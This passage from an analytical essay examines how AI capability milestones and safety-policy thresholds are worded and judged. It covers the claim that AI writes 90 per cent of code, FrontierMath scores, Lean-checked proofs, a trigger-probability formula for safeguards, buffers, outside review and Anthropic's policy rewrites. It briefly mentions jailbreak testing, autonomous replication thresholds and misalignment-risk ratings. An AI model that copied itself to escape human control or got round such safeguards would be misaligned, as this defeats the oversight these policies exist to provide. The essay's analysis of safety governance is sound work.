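That October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90 per cent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Many news reports quoted only the first statement.

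Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* worked through the possible readings of the 90% figure. Merged code is code that programmers have added to a shared code base.

| What counts as "the code", autumn 2025 | AI's share | Prediction fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|
| Code across the whole software industry | Well short of 90 per cent, according to ITPro | No |
| Merged lines at Anthropic as a whole | About half, on Redwood's estimate | No |
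| Merged lines on some Anthropic teams | About 90 per cent | Yes, for those teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90 per cent than 50 | Perhaps |

The last two choices can greatly change AI's measured share. Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines of code in a month, half of them written by AI. Its staff also have AI write 400,000 lines of short scripts that they run once and throw away. AI wrote 50 per cent of the merged code but 90 per cent of all the code, even though nobody disagrees about who wrote any line.

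ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took the prediction to cover the whole industry and judged that it had failed. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot about the prediction, and the chatbot gave it an F. Redwood used the reading most favourable to Amodei, that the prediction covered only Anthropic, and still concluded that it had missed its date. Redwood expected AI's share of the company's merged code to reach 90 per cent between nine and fifteen months after the prediction.

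That seems to be roughly what happened. In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, as Fortune (2026) reports. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), planned a year earlier as mockery of the original quotation, concedes that it might well be true of lines of code. AI Forecast Ledger still lists the prediction as missed. Both can be right, because an event that comes too late for the forecast still crosses the threshold. A safety policy that used the same sentence as a threshold would need to specify whose code counts, but not when AI would write it.

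Counting lines is also a poor way to measure how much faster AI makes programmers, which is what most people wanted to know. Redwood guessed that AI could write 90 per cent of Anthropic's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive, since much of that code would be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October study, reported by Ars Technica, which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. If Redwood is right, Amodei could have given an exact definition and an audited figure, and readers still wouldn't have known how much more productive programmers had become.

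### Scores that nobody argued about

Other forecasts have resolved with hardly any argument. FrontierMath, released by Epoch AI in 2024, is a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, so nobody has to judge partly correct proofs. Benjamin Todd, who scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), had predicted a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

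The format of the test partly explains this, but so does the size of the gap. When a score is almost three times the cut-off, no plausible change in the set-up would reverse the verdict. FrontierMath results have been less clear when scores were closer to a possible cut-off. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent, and the following April Epoch measured the released version at about 10 per cent. The two figures came from different versions of the model, tested under different conditions on different selections of problems. A bet on whether o3 would reach 20 per cent would have depended on whose figure counted. The choice of harness can cause the same problem, as it did when ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra fell on opposite sides of 90 per cent.

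### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a stricter kind of milestone. To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Mathematicians who distrust each other, or the AI that found the proof, can each run the checker and get the same answer.

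People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they intended. If a definition accidentally describes a simpler object, Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But reading a page of definitions is far easier than checking a proof hundreds of pages long, and other mathematicians can repeat the check. The harness doesn't matter either, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on the tools, hints or amount of computation used to produce it.

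Above all, when the milestone is proving a theorem, the test and the concept hardly differ. A checked proof gives someone who asked for it what they wanted, whereas a high benchmark score is a sign of mathematical ability. Cotra reports in a review that in the early summer of 2026 AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, which proof checkers verified. More have followed, including proofs of famous conjectures.

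Cotra gave a 20 per cent chance that during 2026 an AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. After the summer's results, Cotra announced that this had happened. Several people replied that AI agents could find the mathematics but couldn't explain it well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra then called the forecast ambiguous, but maintained that AI had beaten it "in spirit" because the forecast had mainly been about the mathematics.

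Credit is harder still to divide when people and several models work on the same result. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one model proposed the solution and another put it into checkable form.

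Mathematicians and companies have responded with incompatible authorship conventions. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic names Claude as the author.

Some of this is a disagreement about the purpose of authorship, such as establishing who should answer for mistakes, and the rest comes from vagueness. Suppose a mathematician gives a model only a conjecture, and it finds a proof. In a second case the mathematician also suggests a useful lemma, in a third two lemmas, and so on until the model fills in only a routine calculation. The model proved the theorem by itself in the first case but not in the last, yet no single hint seems to make the difference. Lean would verify the proof in every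 case, so the threshold "AI proves this theorem" is about as precise as a threshold can be, but adding "autonomously" makes it vague.

### What separates the settled cases from the rest

The table sorts these disputes by their main source, which is one of the five general sources of boundary disputes, and by four features of the wording. "Outside judge" means someone other than the party making the claim.

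| Milestone | Main source of dispute | Fixed test? | Outside judge? | Stated harness or conditions? | Distance from the concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, 2014 | Ambiguity about the pass mark | No | Only for the count | Partly | Far from intelligence | Widely rejected |
| Turing test, 2025 | Poor match with the concept | No, though the study fixed its own | No | Yes, in the study | Far from intelligence | Passed in the version used |
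| "Weakly general AI" | Vague and outdated conditions | Yes, but one no longer runs | Yes, if people disagree | Partly | Moderate | Open in February 2026 |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Lack of official marking for OpenAI | Yes | Yes, used only by Google | Yes | Close to contest mathematics, far from research | Settled by Google's result |
| AI writes 90 per cent of code | Ambiguity | No | No | No | Far from productivity | Missed its date, probably true later at Anthropic |
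| 32 per cent on FrontierMath | None at 94 per cent | Yes | Yes | Partly | Close to solving hard set problems | Settled |
| AI's proof of a given theorem | None once people agree on the formal statement | Yes | Yes, a proof checker | Not needed | Almost none | Settled |
| Credit for that proof | Vagueness | No | No | No | None, since credit is the concept | Disputed |

All three settled milestones had a fixed test and an outside judge who applied it. Neither was enough alone. The Metaculus question had definite tests, but nobody was required to run them, and the Reading contest had an adjudicator, but nobody had the authority to define a pass. The Olympiad organisers had both the problems and the authority to define a gold medal, so Google's claim needed no defence.

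Even with a judge and an exact number, a dispute can stay unresolved if the measurement is too noisy. When METR assessed whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, the estimate was too uncertain to settle the question. By contrast, OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" included no criterion a judge could apply.

The settled milestones also tend to be narrow. It is easier to agree that a model has solved six Olympiad problems than that it has become generally intelligent, partly because the first claim covers much less. A checked proof can be both easy to agree on and significant, but only because a theorem is valuable in itself. No similar check exists for whether a model can help a novice build a weapon.

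These eight rows can't show how much each feature matters. Most of the cases are famous because people argued about them, and milestones that caused no dispute are harder to find. The entries under "distance from the concept" are also judgements made with the outcome known. In the FrontierMath case, a wide margin helped settle the question as well as clear wording, since the best score was almost three times the forecast.

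Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026 are a useful check because Cotra wrote them all before knowing which would be hard to judge. By mid-August, two had unclear verdicts, the mathematics paper and organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. One of the two AI models helping with the scoring rated the party task as probably done by an AI but undocumented, and the other did not. Neither forecast named a test or a judge, which fits the pattern.

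But another of the ten, organising a wedding for 100 guests, was just as loosely worded, and Cotra easily ruled that AI had not done it, because no system had come close. Loose wording caused trouble only when a system was near the boundary. Similarly, people give precise wording too much credit when a system has gone far past the boundary. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of distance, someone would have to classify the wording of every AI question on a forecasting site before looking at the outcomes, then compare only the questions that ended close to the boundary.

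Cotra is cautious about the milestones whose outcomes are clearest, because the ten tasks were chosen partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. Developers can train a model on anything that a program can score. A threshold that relies on such a test is therefore likely to be crossed before systems have the broader ability it was meant to detect. This fault is tolerable if the threshold serves as an early warning, but serious if it is used to claim that the ability has arrived.

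## Deciding when a model is close to the line

An early warning helps only if people have decided beforehand how to respond. They will have to act on uncertain evidence and often apply a definition with borderline cases. Courts face both problems regularly, so legal theory is a good place to start.

### Rules, standards and the uses of vagueness

A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a law that tells motorists to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ mainly in whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. A rule takes more work to write because legislators have to study the subject first. A standard leaves much of that work to drivers, who must predict what a court will say, and to courts, which decide after the event. A rule is therefore worth the extra work when the same situation arises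 thousands of times, and a standard suits cases that are rare and unlike each other.

Only a few companies train models that might be dangerous, and each model differs from the last, which favours a standard over a precise rule. But a court usually applies a standard after the harm has happened, which is too late for a biological attack. Someone has to work out what the standard requires before the model is released, so choosing a standard saves much less work than it otherwise would.

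Rules give certainty but can be gamed. A developer that knows California's line is 10^26 operations can stop at 9.9 × 10^25. Rules also misclassify models near the line, catching some harmless ones and missing some dangerous ones. Under a standard such as "significantly help", a developer can't safely stop just short of the line, because nobody knows where it is, but it can choose the reading that suits it. A standard's errors are also harder to predict, since two judges may treat the same model differently.

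Some legal philosophers think vagueness is worth these drawbacks. Timothy Endicott argues that a precise rule can be more arbitrary than a vague one. If a law against child neglect banned leaving a child under ten alone for more than 45 minutes, some careful parents would break it while some careless ones complied. Jeremy Waldron argues that a vague standard can guide people by making them think. A driver who must keep to a reasonable speed has to watch for ice and schoolchildren. Similarly, a developer that must prevent "significant" help to weapons makers has to consider ways its model could help them that no test covers.

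Roy Sorensen, who shares Williamson's view that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can know, denies that vagueness has any function in law. He attributes its apparent benefits to other things, such as general wording, or leaving a decision to someone who will know more later. For example, "reasonable speed" lets a court take account of ice that the legislators could not foresee. In a true borderline case, he argues, further inquiry cannot reveal the answer, so a judge who has to rule can only pretend to discover it.

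Whoever is right, Sorensen's distinction is useful to drafters. If a laboratory trial due in six months could show whether a model is over the line, the policy should let someone decide after the results arrive. If people would still disagree after seeing every result, waiting won't help, and the drafters should stipulate a cut-off.

### How likely a crossing has to be

Suppose a company cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold and must decide whether to switch on safeguards. If it acts and the model was below the line, it pays the cost of a false alarm, C_false, such as months of delay. If it waits and the model was above the line, the cost is C_miss, the harm that the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost. Let p be the probability that the model is over the line. Then

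expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of waiting = p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging gives the trigger rule:

act when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability of a crossing passes 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

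METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic shows how early that can be. The threshold is a factor of 2, and Mowshowitz gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Assume that the interval has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true multiple, and that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the multiple follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is

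σ = ln(3 / 1.3) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.254

On a bell curve, 10 per cent of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. The chance that the true multiple exceeds 2 therefore reaches 10 per cent when the central estimate is

2 × e^(−1.28 × 0.254) ≈ 1.44

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Central estimate at that point |
|---|---|---|
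| The same | 50% | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.7 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.4 |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.1 |

With a central estimate of about 2, the probability that the model has crossed the line is close to a half. A company that considered acting too late nine times as bad as acting too early should have acted well before METR reported. If the uncertainty was similar in September, Anthropic's published figure of "at least 1.5" was already high enough to justify acting.

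The result depends somewhat on the assumptions. METR said that figures of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, which is a looser claim than a 90 per cent interval. If the range from 1.3 to 3 covered only 80 per cent of the probability, the trigger would fall to about 1.3, and if it covered 95 per cent, the trigger would rise to about 1.5. Halving the standard deviation would raise the trigger to 1.7, so a company that gathers better evidence can safely wait longer.

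The rule also works when people disagree slightly about where the line is. Suppose they cannot agree whether a "dramatic" acceleration begins at 1.8, 2 or 2.2, and we give each figure equal weight. At a central estimate of 1.44, the average probability of being over the line is about 11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the line is set at 2. The measurement error is so large that the disagreement about the definition hardly matters. It would matter a great deal if the candidates were 1.5 and 5, or if people disagreed about what to measure.

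The formula takes the costs as given, and the answer depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a false alarm costs a developer $100 million, and a miss causes $900 million of damage, of which the developer pays a tenth. If all the damage is counted, the developer should act once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold reaches 100 / (100 + 900), or 10 per cent. If the developer counts only its own losses, it would wait until the chance reaches 100 / (100 + 90), or about 53 per cent. This is a good reason not to let the developer alone choose the trigger.

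### Buffers and their blurred edges

A buffer builds this caution into the policy. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model's effective scale was still one sixth of the dangerous level. It also required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective scale. A model just below the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

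When Anthropic reviewed its scaling policy's first year, it found that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with the techniques it had. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and it dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

A buffer measured in scale also leaves less time as progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly growth in the policy's example, a model takes about ten months to grow sixfold. If progress were twice as fast, it would take about five, which may be too little time to build the safeguards.

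Google DeepMind's framework uses an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that the company assumes the alert will always come before the model reaches that level. A test can miss an ability, or the ability can appear suddenly between two rounds. Buffers protect poorly in both cases, though they work well when abilities grow gradually.

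Another objection is that a buffer only moves the problem, because "close to the threshold" is as vague as the threshold. This is true, and is known as higher-order vagueness, but mistakes at the edge of a buffer do little harm because acting and waiting have almost the same expected loss there. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, the two are equal when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 10 per cent. At 12 per cent, the expected loss is 1.08 for waiting and 0.88 for acting. If a company keeps arguing until the probability reaches 50 per cent, the expected loss is 4.5 for waiting and 0.5 for acting.

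The edge still needs a stipulated number, or a developer could put off its safeguards at every release.

### Who has to prove what

A policy can also deal with uncertainty by assigning a burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This replaced a fixed set of tests, which changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The safeguards stay off if someone has to prove that it has crossed, but go on if the developer has to prove that it hasn't. Putting the burden on the developer therefore has the same effect as a low trigger probability, without anyone having to state a figure.

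Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model had crossed the biological threshold, because it could not rule that out. This approach becomes less informative as models improve. Once models pass every quick test, a developer can no longer rule much out, so the safeguards stay on whether the real risk is 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

The approach also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence it could use to press governments and competitors to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made a "weak external case". Being unable to rule out danger is a good reason for one company to be careful, but a competitor can reasonably ask for evidence that the danger exists.

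### Graded responses

The trigger formula suggests a different starting point for each safeguard, so that a dispute over a single verdict doesn't affect everything from record-keeping to a halt in development. If logging critical work is so small a burden that a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, logging should start at a probability of 1 per cent, which in the METR example means a central estimate of 1.1. An outside review with a ratio of nine to one should start at 1.4, and a halt so disruptive that a false alarm would do as much harm as a miss should wait until 2. With an estimate of 1.7, the company would already be logging its work and undergoing review, and nobody would need to agree on whether it had crossed a single threshold.

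In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) into a checkpoint. Reaching it prompts more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 roadmap of safety goals also includes proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of government policies that become stricter as risk rises.

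The disadvantage is that each level has its own boundary, and a company can dispute them one by one. Grading can also hide a weakening of the company's commitments. Anthropic said that replication at the level it had first set didn't need the stronger safeguards. That may be right, but the change also removed an automatic duty.

### Panels and outside reviewers

A company that estimates the probability itself has an interest in a low estimate. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, the highest score for any company's advisory committee. The group assesses how capable a model is and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, although the board can reverse their decision. An internal panel may make a company's judgements more consistent, but it gives outsiders little extra reason to trust them.

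Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the published version omits so much that readers cannot assess its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The review terms are fairly strong, since reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, they see a report with almost nothing removed, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

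The weakness is that Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the company's own reading of an imprecise threshold helps determine whether an outsider gets to check that reading. In August the company judged that it was below the threshold, and readers learned that a crossing was plausible only because Anthropic had given METR access anyway. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has been able to request a review, which partly fixes this.

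On a literal reading, Anthropic can also meet the threshold without triggering the full review, because the review applies to reports on a *model* that crosses the threshold. The November announcement exposed this gap when Anthropic determined that its expected progress had met the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that the model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents and notes that both can be true. The safeguards listed for the threshold include an outside reviewer anyway, so the gap matters less in this case.

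Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they studied had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors and four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. That would suit capability thresholds, since a better harness can overturn a finding that a model is below the line.

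Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If these evaluators publish the reasons for their judgments, they could gradually make the wording of thresholds more precise, as courts do with legal standards by deciding cases. For example, "significantly help" would be much easier to apply after ten published judgments on real models.

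### From fixed levels to argued cases

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more capable models. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above for later. The February 2026 rewrite dropped fixed levels for future models and instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, their systems will not make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. Safety engineers call this kind of structured, evidence-backed argument a safety case.

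Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found that listing controls for future models in advance was "overly rigid", and that preset capability levels were hard to apply. One company alone might also have been unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the requirements loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

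Critics object that the rewrite removed a commitment that others could check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For level 3, an outsider could compare the company's controls with a written standard. There is no such standard for judging whether an argument is "strong". Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead would not cause the same reaction.

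Williams and Freund nonetheless came to view the rewrite more favourably. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would break. The old levels were also harder to check than they looked, because the highest ones had no content and Anthropic decided which level applied.

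Outsiders can check an argument too, though it takes more work than checking a list. METR (2026) found that the reasoning in the company's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. No one could have assessed that reasoning if the company had only announced that a model belonged at level 2.

Some of the new safety goals are also quite precise. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal had a baseline, a date and a comparison, which most capability thresholds lack. But Anthropic assessed the result itself, and although meeting the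 goal shows that its testing improved, it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Until third parties have that authority, no one outside a developer can make a binding decision about whether its argument is good enough.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

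The rewrite was one of several changes that Anthropic made as its models became more capable.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint, and the sixfold buffer goes | The ability did not need stronger safeguards, and nobody could predict the right buffer |
| May 2025 | The level 3 security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | Too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much |
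| February 2026 | Automating entry-level AI research is no longer a threshold | Part of the general rewrite |
| April 2026 | "Double" refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found two meanings |
| July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace does not count, however much AI contributes | The threshold should catch progress that feeds on itself |

The July change settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but it has not accelerated. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway one. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

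The timing of some policy changes looks bad. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied level 3 safeguards. It dropped the threshold for entry-level research two weeks after reporting that this threshold was becoming hard to rule out. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic also removed a 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Stelling and colleagues found commitments across the industry that had weakened without a clear justification, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models reached the highest cyber threshold.

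However, honest drafters would also tend to change a definition at the same moments, because people discover its faults when they first have to apply it. Nobody needed to ask how to treat a slowing pace until AI was doing much of the research. The July wording also didn't let Anthropic avoid the threshold, which the company declared met four months later. The timing of a change alone therefore can't show whether a company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a duty.

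A company could provide better evidence by judging its current models under both the old wording and the new. If the verdicts agree, the change has had no immediate effect. If only the old wording would have triggered safeguards, the company should have to explain why those safeguards are unnecessary. The company could also apply a looser wording only to models it starts training after the change. Anthropic's public changelog and marked-up drafts let outsiders make part of this comparison, though the reasons for changes are sometimes missing. Williams and Freund found no explanation of why the rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological weapons.

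### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They reviewed five frameworks published between 2023 and 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, and their main complaint is that companies write as if a test shows what a model can do, when it shows only the least the model can do. They reprint sentences from the frameworks with the missing qualifications added, such as "we believe" and "we assess". Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but the views in it are their own.

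They also found that no framework provided for assigning probabilities. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk it creates, how reliable its safeguards are, and how much risk it will accept. They also want it to state how often its tests wrongly clear or wrongly flag a model, and what balance it wants between the two errors. That balance is the ratio of costs in the trigger formula. Unless a company states it, nobody can show that the company acted too late by its own standards.

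An obvious objection is that such numbers would be guesses, and that companies would have an incentive to guess low. Collman and colleagues accept that they would be guesses, but think a company should publish them and revise them as it learns more. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would stop. Rough figures are enough for some decisions. If the trigger is 10 per cent, a company that puts the chance of a crossing between 20 and 60 per cent doesn't need to narrow the range. A range of 1 to 30 per cent would not settle whether the trigger had been reached. Collman and colleagues also ask for a figure for dangers that nobody has thought of, which is the least convincing part of their proposal because that figure would be even less reliable.

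Anthropic's rewrite partly answers the criticism. Its risk reports must now assess the overall risk, cover its most capable internal models and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. But the August report still rated the misalignment risk in words, as "low".

Collman and colleagues consider an extinction-level disaster very likely, so they expect honest numbers to show that development should stop. People who disagree with them about that can still want the numbers published. If one side puts the chance of a crossing at 5 per cent and the other at 50, they disagree about the evidence, and better tests might help. If both put it at 5 per cent, but one would act at 1 per cent and the other at 10, they disagree about how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed crossing, which no test of the model will settle.
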